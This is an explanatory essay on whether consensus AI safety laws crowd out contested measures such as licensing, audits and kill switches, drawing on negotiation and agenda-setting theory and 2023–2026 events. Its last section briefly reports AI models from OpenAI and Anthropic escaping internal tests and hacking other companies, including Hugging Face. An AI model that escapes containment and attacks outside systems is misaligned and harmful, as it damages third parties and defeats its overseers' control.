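# Do consensus AI policies crowd out contested safety measures?

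## Consensus measures, contested measures and what crowding out means

AI safety policy consists of the laws, international agreements and company promises meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Consensus measures are policies that have broad support and place little burden on those companies, such as a duty to publish a document on how they manage risk. Contested measures are policies that an organised group, usually the developers themselves, resists because they would burden it heavily or remove its control over a decision. One example is a regulator's power to forbid the release of a model.

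Legislators have so far passed mostly consensus measures. Some advocates of stricter rules fear that each such law makes contested measures less likely to pass, while others expect it to make them more likely. The disagreement matters for deciding which measures to campaign and vote for.

### What nearly everyone accepts

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, is a convenient summary of where AI policies agree. It runs to June 2026 and covers nine texts: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the code of practice that spells out the EU AI Act's duties for frontier developers, the commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators.

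Four obligations appear in all nine. A developer must have a safety framework, a document that names the severe harms its models could cause and explains how the company guards against them. It must also assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities, take steps to reduce the risks it finds, and publish the framework, often with the commercially sensitive parts blacked out.

Several other measures come close to universal:

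- Security rules oblige a developer to protect its systems and its models' weights, the numbers a thief would need in order to run a copy. Every text except Anthropic's includes them.
- Whistleblower protection forbids a company to punish employees who warn the authorities about dangerous or unlawful practices. Seven of the nine texts have it.
- Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell the authorities about serious accidents within a set time. Three of the state bills typically allow 15 days, or 24 hours where someone's life is in imminent danger.

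Public testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also belong on the list, though they are government bodies rather than duties on companies. By mid-2026, the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

Most of these measures produce information, which is the main argument for them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. They recommended whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm after release, so that later policy could rest on better evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report around the time he vetoed a much stricter bill.

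The CSIS comparison establishes somewhat less agreement than nine separate endorsements would. CSIS attributes the convergence to "coevolution", in which the same few companies commented on most of the texts and some of the same experts helped write them. Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California report and was also vice-chair of a working group on the European code. The texts also agree more on general requirements than on details, so two governments can both require a "risk assessment" but mean different models and different risks. California's 2025 law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations by companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's heaviest duties begin at a tenth of that computation, and its regulators can add smaller models by name.

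### What remains in dispute

The contested measures differ more from one another, and each exists in milder and harsher versions.

- Licensing forbids a company to release a model, or in stricter versions to train one, until a regulator has approved it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that one Senate bill would set up such a regime, which in their view formalises what the Trump administration already does in effect.
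- A mandatory independent audit obliges a developer to let outsiders test its models or check whether it follows its own framework. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens the auditors to financial accounting firms.
- A power to block lets the government stop a release or order a company to withdraw a model already in use. A related duty, the "kill switch", obliges developers to keep the technical means of shutting a model down.
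- Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its models do to others. It can rest on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, as in the Senate draft that Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described.
- Limits on computing power cap the main input to training. One House draft goes further and would let CAISI require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", according to Hashim and colleagues.
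- A pause stops the training of more capable models altogether until developers meet some condition, such as a demonstration of safety.

How strong each of these measures is depends on its details. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October 2026, officials who wanted to block a model would have to petition a federal court, and the court would not have to defer to their judgment. Other bills would let the Commerce Secretary block a model directly. Both count as a "power to block", but a company has far more reason to fear the direct version.

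### Agreed, cheap and changeable

Agreement and low cost usually go together, since companies seldom fight a rule that requires what they already do, but there are exceptions in both directions. CSIS describes whistleblower protection as "highly effective but low-cost", yet the final text of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, leaves out the whistleblower protection that was in the first. Nearly everyone accepts security in principle, though keeping a model's weights safe from a capable foreign intelligence service would be very expensive. That agreement probably survives because a general duty to have security measures lets the company decide how much protection is enough, which is the expensive part.

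Likewise, a duty to publish a safety framework places little burden on a company as long as the law does not specify how good the framework must be. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, a group that scores companies' risk management, in which the highest-scoring company with a published framework got 34%.

Measures also move between the consensus and contested groups, and independent audits have moved furthest. They were in an early version of the RAISE Act but met fierce opposition and disappeared from the signed text. California legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final version. Illinois then kept them as a binding requirement. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed a federal plan for mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'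 AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that later that month the heads of several leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included an external auditor. By early December six companies had agreed to hire one before the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Part of this is a real change in what companies will accept, but part may be a change in what the word "audit" covers. The accord is voluntary. Anthropic's leaked draft made outside evaluation compulsory, but it let evaluators certify themselves without a licence or official standards. Testing a model well is also hard, even for a demanding auditor. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it an open technical and policy challenge. Anyone who says that audits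 have become a consensus measure should check whether the opponents gave way or the measure lost the parts they objected to.

Measures also move in the other direction. OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, when no legislature was close to imposing it, and the state laws that had passed by 2025 included no licensing requirement.

### Crowding out as a comparison of two chances

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the window for AI policy was wide open and that Anthropic's weak bill "could slam it shut". The text of the White House accord suggests instead that voluntary steps could lead to binding rules. After listing those steps, it adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Comparing these claims requires a more precise definition of crowding out.

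For a given weak measure, strong measure and date, let *p* be the chance that the strong measure is law by that date if the weak one is not adopted, and let *q* be the chance if it is. The weak measure crowds out the strong one if *q* is smaller than *p*, enables it if *q* is larger, and has no effect on it if the two are equal.

Both numbers describe the same legislature in the same circumstances, with only the weak measure changed. Only one of the two situations ever happens, so nobody can observe both *p* and *q*. Crowding out is therefore a counterfactual claim about what would have happened otherwise.

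Whether a measure appears to have been crowded out can depend on when someone checks. If a weak law postpones a licensing law from 2028 to 2032, someone who checks in 2030 will find crowding out, but someone who checks in 2035 will find no effect. For a technology that changes as fast as AI, the four-year delay might be most of the harm.

Whether crowding out occurs also depends on which strong measure is considered. An incident-reporting law might make audits more likely by giving auditors something to examine, but have no effect on the chance of a pause.

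The value of *p* also depends on what "not adopted" would mean in practice. If the weak bill fails, the result could be no law at all, or a second attempt next year with a different majority.

The loss can't exceed *p*. If a strong bill had a 3% chance to begin with, the weak one can lower that chance by at most three percentage points. Crowding out is therefore a serious worry only where the strong measure had a real chance of passing. This is why the worry is more serious in late 2026, when there are several federal bills that would let the government block a model, than it was two years earlier.

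The definition fits best when legislators take up the two measures separately, which they don't always do. In November 2026, three House members outlined a single bill that combined safety frameworks and incident reporting with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). For a package like that, the weak measure in the comparison is whatever would remain if negotiators removed the contested parts.

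### Why counting past cases misleads

It is hard to estimate *p* and *q* from how often strong laws have followed weak ones and how often they have passed where no weak law existed, because weak and strong laws have common causes. Rising public concern makes both more likely, and a hostile legislature blocks both.

An invented example shows how this can distort the count. Suppose half of all legislatures face a worried public and half an indifferent one. Where the public is worried, the strong measure has a 40% chance of passing without the weak one and a 30% chance with it. Where the public is indifferent, the chances are 4% and 2%. The weak measure lowers the strong one's chances in both groups, and the averages are 22% without it (*p*) and 16% with it (*q*). But legislatures facing a worried public also pass the weak measure more often, say 80% of them against 20% of the others. A later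 count would then find the strong measure in about 24% of the places that adopted the weak one and about 11% of the places that did not. That would look like strong evidence of enabling, even though the weak measure crowds out the strong one in this example.

A simple tally of laws can also wrongly suggest crowding out, because legislators often turn to a weak measure when a strong one has just failed. California's governor vetoed the stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and a year later he signed the lighter SB 53 by the same senator. A tally would list California as a state with a weak law and no strong one, but SB 53 can't have caused the veto because the veto came first.

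CSIS judged in mid-2026 that the kill switch had "lost traction", since none of the newer state bills it examined contained one. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced a federal bill to require one, which two House members, one from each party, introduced on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, connected the bill to a hacking incident that involved an OpenAI model. That incident seems a likelier cause than the weaker disclosure laws that several states already had. A disclosure law would deserve some of the credit if it had helped bring the hack to light, but the order of events alone doesn't establish that link.

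More useful evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign whether people see a weak policy, and from close study of cases where the reasons for each decision are on record. Survey answers are only indirect evidence of how Congress would vote, though, and a single case may not be representative, even if it is well documented.

The worry about crowding out usually also assumes that the contested measures matter most for safety, which should be tested. Industry resistance shows that a measure would be costly or would take control away from companies, but a costly measure can still be badly designed. If a licensing scheme would prevent few accidents, a weak law that crowds it out does little harm.

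A weak measure could make *q* differ from *p* in either direction. It could lower the chance of a strong measure by using up legislators' time, persuading people that the problem is under control, or legally barring other governments from going further. It could raise that chance by creating an agency with staff and expertise, revealing dangers, or making the next step cheaper for the companies that would otherwise fight it.

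## Why agreements shrink to what the least willing party accepts

An AI agreement that needs every party's consent can go no further than the most reluctant party will accept. This limit could explain weak agreements without any crowding out.

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal made this argument in a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, under the name "law of the least ambitious program". Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, give Underdal's wording: collective action will be limited to measures "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The law depends on three conditions:

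- Unanimity: every government that the decision will bind must consent to it.
- A known reversion outcome: the parties know what will happen if they reach no agreement. Underdal assumed that each government would then go its own way.
- No side payments: nobody buys consent with money or with concessions on another subject.

Underdal later narrowed the law to pivotal parties, those the agreement can't do without. A country whose absence makes little difference has no real veto, because the others can go ahead without it.

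### Three governments and one scale

Suppose three governments are negotiating a joint AI rule whose strictness can range from 0 (no rule) to 10. The lenient government prefers 2, the moderate one 5 and the strict one 9. Each government likes an outcome less the further that outcome is from its preference. If the talks fail, strictness stays at 0.

Underdal's law predicts an outcome of 2. The lenient government can hold out for exactly what it wants, since the other two governments prefer 2 to no agreement.

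The lenient government would accept somewhat more than that, though. Having no rule is two points away from its preference, so any strictness below 4 is better for it than no rule. If the strict government can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the others believe the offer is final, the strict government can get almost 4.

Side payments could raise the result further. A rule at 5 is three points from what the lenient government prefers, so that government finds it one point worse than no rule. Compensation worth slightly more than one point would win its consent. The other two governments together gain six points when the rule moves from 2 to 5, so they could provide that compensation and still be better off.

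Under majority rule the result is 5, because the moderate government votes with the strict one against anything lower and with the lenient one against anything higher. The lenient government is then bound by a rule it likes less than no rule at all.

The moderate and strict governments could also leave the lenient one out. By Underdal's law, their agreement would reach 5, while the lenient country stayed at 0. The better option depends on where the dangerous activity takes place. If most frontier developers are in the lenient country, a rule at 2 that covers them could prevent more harm than a rule at 5 that doesn't.

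### Veto players and the joint-decision trap

Political scientists sometimes treat two other theories as versions of Underdal's law, but Hovi and Sprinz show that their predictions differ.

George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose consent a change requires. Adding a veto player either shrinks the range of changes that everyone accepts or leaves it unchanged. In the example, a fourth government that preferred 1 would reject anything at 2 or above, while one that preferred 3 would not change the range.

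According to the theory of veto players, whatever rule is already in force tends to stay, even if it is strict. Suppose an earlier treaty had set the rule at 7. The strict government would veto any weakening and the other two would veto any strengthening, so the rule would stay at 7, five points above what the lenient government wants.

Joint policies can also be hard to change once adopted, a problem Fritz Scharpf called the "joint-decision trap" in 1988. Scharpf studied West Germany, where the federal government often needed the consent of the states, and the European Community, which needed the consent of its member governments. Once such a body has a common policy, a single member that still likes it can block any change, even after circumstances have made the policy unsuitable. The members may also have lost the power to act separately. A joint AI rule written for the models of 2026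 could therefore remain unchanged when much more capable ones are in use.

The theory of veto players also fits legislation better than Underdal's law, because legislatures vote by majority but a bill usually needs the approval of several bodies. California's governor rejected SB 1047 and signed the lighter SB 53, so SB 53 partly reflects what the most reluctant veto player would accept. In the US Senate, opponents can hold up most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed, so a bill's supporters have to persuade someone more reluctant than the median senator.

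### Ways around the least willing party

Hovi and Sprinz describe four limits on Underdal's law, the most obvious being that many bodies don't require unanimity. In a database of international environmental rules that they cite, unanimity or consensus was formally required in 47% of cases, though it was used in 79%. European governments were deadlocked over catalytic converters for small cars in the late 1980s. They agreed on an ambitious standard after majority voting replaced unanimity, though other factors also helped.

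If the parties fail to agree, an existing rule may also stay in force, so any supporter with a veto can preserve it. In 1990, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the economic sanctions on Iraq. Once the sanctions were in force, any permanent member could keep them in place by vetoing a resolution to lift them.

For the same reason, unanimity can protect an ambitious policy. At the 1996–97 conference on the EU treaties, Britain proposed measures to limit the effects of rulings by the European Court of Justice. The proposals were less ambitious than the existing treaties, and they failed because they needed everyone's consent.

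The order of votes can also affect which rule passes. Suppose the lenient and strict governments from the example are considering rules of strictness 2 and 3.5, and will have no rule if they reject both. If they vote on 3.5 first, the lenient government rejects it, knowing that the strict one will then accept 2. If they vote on 2 first, the strict government rejects it, knowing that the lenient one prefers 3.5 to nothing.

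Governments at AI summits have few of these ways to avoid a weak agreement. They adopt the declarations by consensus, and when the summits began, the more willing governments had no earlier agreement to defend.

### Depth against participation

A treaty that many countries join and obey can still achieve little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They defined a treaty's depth as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States easily comply with a shallow treaty, so high compliance may only mean that the treaty required little. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because a state that gives up more also has more to gain by cheating. In a 1998 paper, they recommended starting with a few committed states and admitting others later.

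In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan showed that adding members makes a treaty shallower when every member has to adopt the same policy. If a treaty can set different duties for different members, a reluctant state can join without weakening the others' duties. In the example, the lenient government could take on a duty at 2 while the other two took on duties at 5.

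Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested whether more demanding treaties attract fewer members, using more than 200 global environmental treaties, in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013). Fewer countries joined treaties with more specific obligations, but they did not avoid those with monitoring and enforcement. Treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more members. This is some evidence against a general trade-off, but negotiators usually choose terms with likely members in mind and may have included inspections only where they expected countries to accept them. Adding inspections to an AI agreement could therefore still reduce the number of signatories.

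In *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, Victor (2016) favours small groups of willing countries because he thinks large negotiations drift towards "the least ambitious actor who is allowed in the room". He also defends promises that are not legally binding. Research on European acid rain found that governments hesitated to make binding commitments they might fail to keep, but would adopt more ambitious non-binding goals. Around the North Sea, regular high-level conferences and reviews of each country's progress turned such goals into practical plans. AI summits are also high-level conferences, but their declarations contain little that a reviewer could check.

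Victor calls his essay a "thinkpiece" rather than a test of hypotheses. He acknowledges that small groups have a serious problem, because the countries most eager to cut emissions produce a small and shrinking share of them.

Frontier AI is much more concentrated than emissions. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) notes that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the computing power and develop the models. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier developers. That group is small enough, but it isn't made up of willing countries in Victor's sense.

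### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but was not binding. In Seoul six months later, ministers agreed to work towards shared thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe, and intended to develop them before the next summit, in France. Companies made separate pledges in Seoul.

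The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds. Chesterman writes that the meeting replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action", and that many attendees thought it resembled a trade show. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* counts 61 signatories to the Paris text, which the United States and Britain did not sign.

A year later, both signed the New Delhi declaration alongside China, Russia and Iran, according to MeriTalk, an outlet that covers technology in the US government. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, and three more countries joined afterwards. The text, which Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reproduces, offers "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

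| Summit | Who signed | What they promised | What had disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To identify the risks of frontier models and study them together | – |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risk | China's signature |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or Britain | To pursue safe, open, ethical and inclusive AI | The thresholds, the warning of catastrophe, and the American and British signatures |
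| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations, including the US, Britain and China | To cooperate voluntarily on seven subjects, one of them "secure and trusted AI" | Safety as the main subject; the thresholds did not return |

All four summit texts were voluntary, including those from Bletchley and Seoul, so the later summits didn't dismantle strong agreements. Between 2024 and 2026, the governments mainly lost a plan to define severe risk together, which could have become the basis for something stricter.

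The United Nations has even more members, and its results have been similar. In 2024, its members adopted a Global Digital Compact, which set up policy dialogues and a scientific panel that first met in July 2026. According to Chesterman, governments at the 2024 summit had "no appetite and even less money" for a more ambitious institution.

### New members or changed minds

New Delhi looks like a clear case of Underdal's law, since almost everyone signed and the content was minimal. The law predicts how strong an agreement will be for a given set of preferences, so it can explain why the texts became weaker only if more reluctant governments joined or existing members became more reluctant.

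Newcomers probably weren't the main cause. If they had been, the governments that signed at Bletchley should still have wanted something stronger among themselves. The American government, at least, no longer did. A new administration took office in January 2025, and in Paris the following month Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain also took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI safety institutes.

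Paris fits the law less well. Once the United States had refused to sign, its reluctance no longer limited the others, yet they didn't restore the thresholds. The French hosts may have already weakened the text in the hope of an American signature, which would be consistent with the law. Britain's explanation for not signing is harder to reconcile with it. Officials in London said that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. If Britain stayed out because the text did too little, it was not the least ambitious party, though it may also have wanted to stay close to Washington.

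The hosts had also changed the subject, with Britain choosing safety and India emphasising AI's impact and the distribution of its benefits. Underdal's law assumes that proposals can be ranked on a single scale of ambition, so it explains little about a move from catastrophic risk to access for poorer countries. The later text may be more ambitious on its own subject.

The talks between the United States and China are a useful comparison because they involve only two parties. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the first round, in 2023 and 2024, as modest. According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), the two governments then held no official AI talks for two years, until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026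 to begin a new dialogue.

At a summit in September, China and the US agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to discuss risks and benefits. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. After Trump and Xi met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

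Limiting the parties to the United States and China did not produce a deep agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the November meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The United States therefore appears to be the less willing party on joint regulation of AI companies, and its agreements with China contain none.

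Trump's statement is evidence of his preference that is independent of the weak agreements. Without such evidence the law becomes circular, since one can always point to some reluctant party after a weak deal. Xi's preference is less certain. A leader who expects the other side to refuse can call for cooperation without having to follow through, so China might prove less willing than it appears if Washington ever accepted.

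A shift in preferences, above all in Washington, better explains why the declarations became weaker. The need for consensus explains why a change in one important government could so strongly affect a text that nearly 90 parties signed.

### Weak content and blocked progress

Underdal's law supports the claim that consensus produces weak agreements. Because it describes a single negotiation, it doesn't support the further claim, made by people who worry about crowding out, that weak agreements prevent stronger ones later.

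In the three-government example, the lenient government would veto a rule at 5 whether or not the three had already agreed on 2. The chance of getting 5 is the same either way, so *p* equals *q* and the weak agreement doesn't crowd out the stricter rule. Someone who later counted the agreements could still mistakenly conclude that it did.

The weak agreement might even help the stricter governments. If it stays in force when later talks fail, they can use their own vetoes to block a return to 0.

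Adding a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the example does create a form of crowding out. Before any agreement, the strict government could get almost 4, because the lenient one disliked having no rule. Once a rule at 2 is in force, the strict government loses that leverage, because the lenient one has what it wants and no reason to accept 3. The effect is limited to outcomes between 2 and 4, and it occurs only if the strict government really would have accepted having no rule had its offer been refused.

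That leverage was probably small at the AI summits, because a threat to leave without a deal works only if the other government wants some joint rules, and Trump has rejected global regulation of AI. If the lenient government in the example preferred 0, it would reject anything above 0, and the others would lose no bargaining power by signing a weak text.

Stronger evidence of crowding out at the summits would be a government that was ready to adopt a stronger measure but dropped it because a declaration already existed. The two-party talks offer a small piece of evidence that narrow agreements don't always block broader ones. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, that pledge didn't stop Xi and Trump from agreeing two years later on one that covers all major military operations, though it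 may not have helped them either.

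## How agendas and framing decide which measures get considered

A legislature votes on only a small share of the measures its members draft, so most contested measures fail without a vote. Someone first has to put a measure on the calendar, and few politicians will press for that unless they think the problem is urgent. A consensus measure could therefore crowd out a contested one by taking its place on the calendar, or help it by drawing more people to the subject.

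### Keeping issues off the agenda

E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that the rules and habits of every political institution admit some conflicts and exclude others, which he called the "mobilization of bias". The outcome of a conflict also depends on how many people join it, so a side that is winning in private wants to keep the matter private, while the losing side has a reason to bring in outsiders. For example, a company that can persuade one committee chair to drop a licensing bill gains nothing from a national debate about licensing.

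Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that a group can be powerful without winning any votes if it can confine debate to questions that don't threaten it. Matthew Crenson looked for this kind of power in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949. Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, didn't pass one until 1962. The company had done little open lobbying, and Crenson concluded that officials in Gary avoided the subject because they expected U.S. Steel to object.

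Such cases are hard to document because nobody records the bills that legislators decided not to write. Open pressure is easier to see. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, died in the state senate after a letter from the White House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a sitting senator and will join the chamber that stopped his bill, though his win doesn't prove that voters cared about it.

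Consensus measures can help keep debate on questions that pose little threat to developers, such as what a safety framework should contain, and away from much more threatening ones, such as who may train a model. But they crowd out the more threatening questions only if legislators would otherwise have debated them. Without consensus measures, legislators might have discussed AI safety less or not at all.

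### Windows and bursts

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in Washington. Kingdon found three largely independent processes. Problems gain attention, often through an accident or a striking statistic. Specialists develop solutions, sometimes years before anyone wants them. Politics changes with elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when the three briefly come together, so that leaders who want to act on a problem have a finished proposal ready.

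Kingdon gave several reasons why policy windows close. One is a version of crowding out: once a law has passed, people feel they have dealt with the problem, even if the law does little. Kingdon also described the opposite effect, in which success on one subject opens a window for a similar one. For example, Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, then trucking and railways in 1980.

In *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate* (1977), Jack Walker had found the same pattern in safety law. Congress passed safety laws for cars in 1966, coal mines in 1969 and workplaces generally in 1970. Walker thought the success of the first encouraged senators to look for other safety problems. This gives some support to the idea that early AI laws will enable later ones. But all three laws were substantial and bound industry, so they are weak evidence that a minor law has the same effect. A mine explosion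 that killed 78 people in 1968 also helped the coal mine law pass.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), described policy as staying stable for long periods and then changing in short bursts. Their best-known case is American nuclear power. In the 1950s a small group of officials, legislators and companies controlled nuclear policy, and the public mostly associated nuclear power with cheap energy and progress. Opponents later took the issue to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees, while news coverage turned to accidents and waste. These changes reinforced each other, and the original group lost control.

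A burst of political attention usually leaves behind agencies and rules that shape policy for years after the attention fades, which makes it more important what legislators adopt during one. A weak law that creates a capable agency might be a good use of that attention, but one that only requires companies to publish documents could remain the settled policy until the next crisis.

### Does attention run out?

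Each hour Congress spends on one AI bill takes an hour from the others only if its total time for AI can't grow. Suppose Congress would otherwise spend ten hours this year on contested AI bills. If the total is fixed and a disclosure bill takes two hours, the contested bills get eight. If hearings on the disclosure bill uncover something alarming and Congress adds five hours to the total, they get thirteen.

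Research suggests that issues compete for public attention to some extent. Jian-Hua Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) tracked the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit in American news and polls, and found that they took public attention from one another. A 2023 study by Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that as people paid more attention to the COVID-19 pandemic, they paid less to climate change but did not worry less about it, so issues seem to compete less for people's concern than for their attention.

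Those studies compare different subjects, though, while two AI bills are about the same subject. News about either bill is news about AI, so the bills probably compete less for public attention than a war and a budget deficit do. They may compete more for the time of the few legislators and staff who understand AI.

Floor time, the hours in which a full chamber debates and votes, is the scarce resource that people mention most often. Easy bills use very little of the floor time that a hard bill would need, which weakens the argument that they crowd out hard ones. The House can pass an uncontroversial bill after 40 minutes of debate if two-thirds of those voting agree, and the Senate can pass one in moments if no senator objects, whereas a contested bill can occupy the Senate for a week.

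Easy bills don't move quickly in practice either. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills (Axios, 2024). One of them, the CREATE AI Act, would give researchers access to shared computing power. It did not become law before that Congress ended, so it had to start again. The committee approved it again in June 2026, by 29 votes to 0. Another of the nine would have the federal standards agency prepare AI guidance for small businesses. Congress Docket's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* shows a new version passing the House in February 2026, 17 months after the committee approved the old one.

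*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. All the bills, including the easy ones, seem to be waiting in the same queue, and none of them can have used up floor time.

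The House Science Committee took up ten AI bills at one meeting in June. The bills used up committee time, and this kind of crowding out is most plausible in committees. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that some Democrats complained that the committee had blocked their priorities from consideration. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* also lists amendments that members offered and then withdrew. It is unclear whether any of those priorities would have had a hearing without the ten bills, because the majority chooses what a committee considers and could have refused them anyway.

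Needing votes from several committees is a further obstacle for a broad bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put together a large AI package that faced this requirement. PYMNTS (2026) judged that the package looked like a placeholder until the next Congress met in January.

### The window of 2026

In July 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from internal tests and hacked other companies, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over 1,000 employees of AI companies then signed a letter saying society might need "the option to buy time", and watchdog groups asked Congress to investigate, according to Tech Policy Press (2026).

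The larger surge came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the industry was knowingly building something it might not be able to control. PBS News Hour reported soon afterwards that Coxon's post had more than 70 million views. The warning was old, but Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thought people had simply become scared enough to believe it. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the summer's events had dried out.

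Attention then seemed to attract more attention, much as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI.

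Bullis (2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*) counted dozens of AI bills already introduced in the House and Senate. Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) reported that senators from both parties might introduce another within a week. Several ideas that had recently seemed to have no chance came back, which fits Kingdon's account of solutions waiting for a problem.

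| Measure | Earlier position | What happened by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | In California's vetoed SB 1047; absent from newer state bills | Two House members introduced a bill in July, and Senator John Kennedy planned another; no vote scheduled |
| Outside audits | Legislators removed them from the California and New York laws | In one bill that had cleared a House committee, and in the voluntary White House accord |
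| Ban on superintelligence | No government had come close to adopting one | Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill; no vote scheduled |
| Federal safety board with enforceable standards | No such body existed | Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill at once, and Senator Ted Cruz objected |
| Charging data centres for the new power they need | Protests against data centres across the country in July | The House passed a bill |

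Political support was missing. President Trump called the push to limit AI a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Warner told ABC News that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that none of the senators with new bills could say when a vote might happen.

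Polls help explain why politicians felt able to wait. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites one in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Another found that 60% wanted to slow development for the sake of safety, even if China got ahead. Yet AI ranked only 22nd among the issues that mattered most to voters, and politicians can safely ignore a widespread fear if few people will vote on it.

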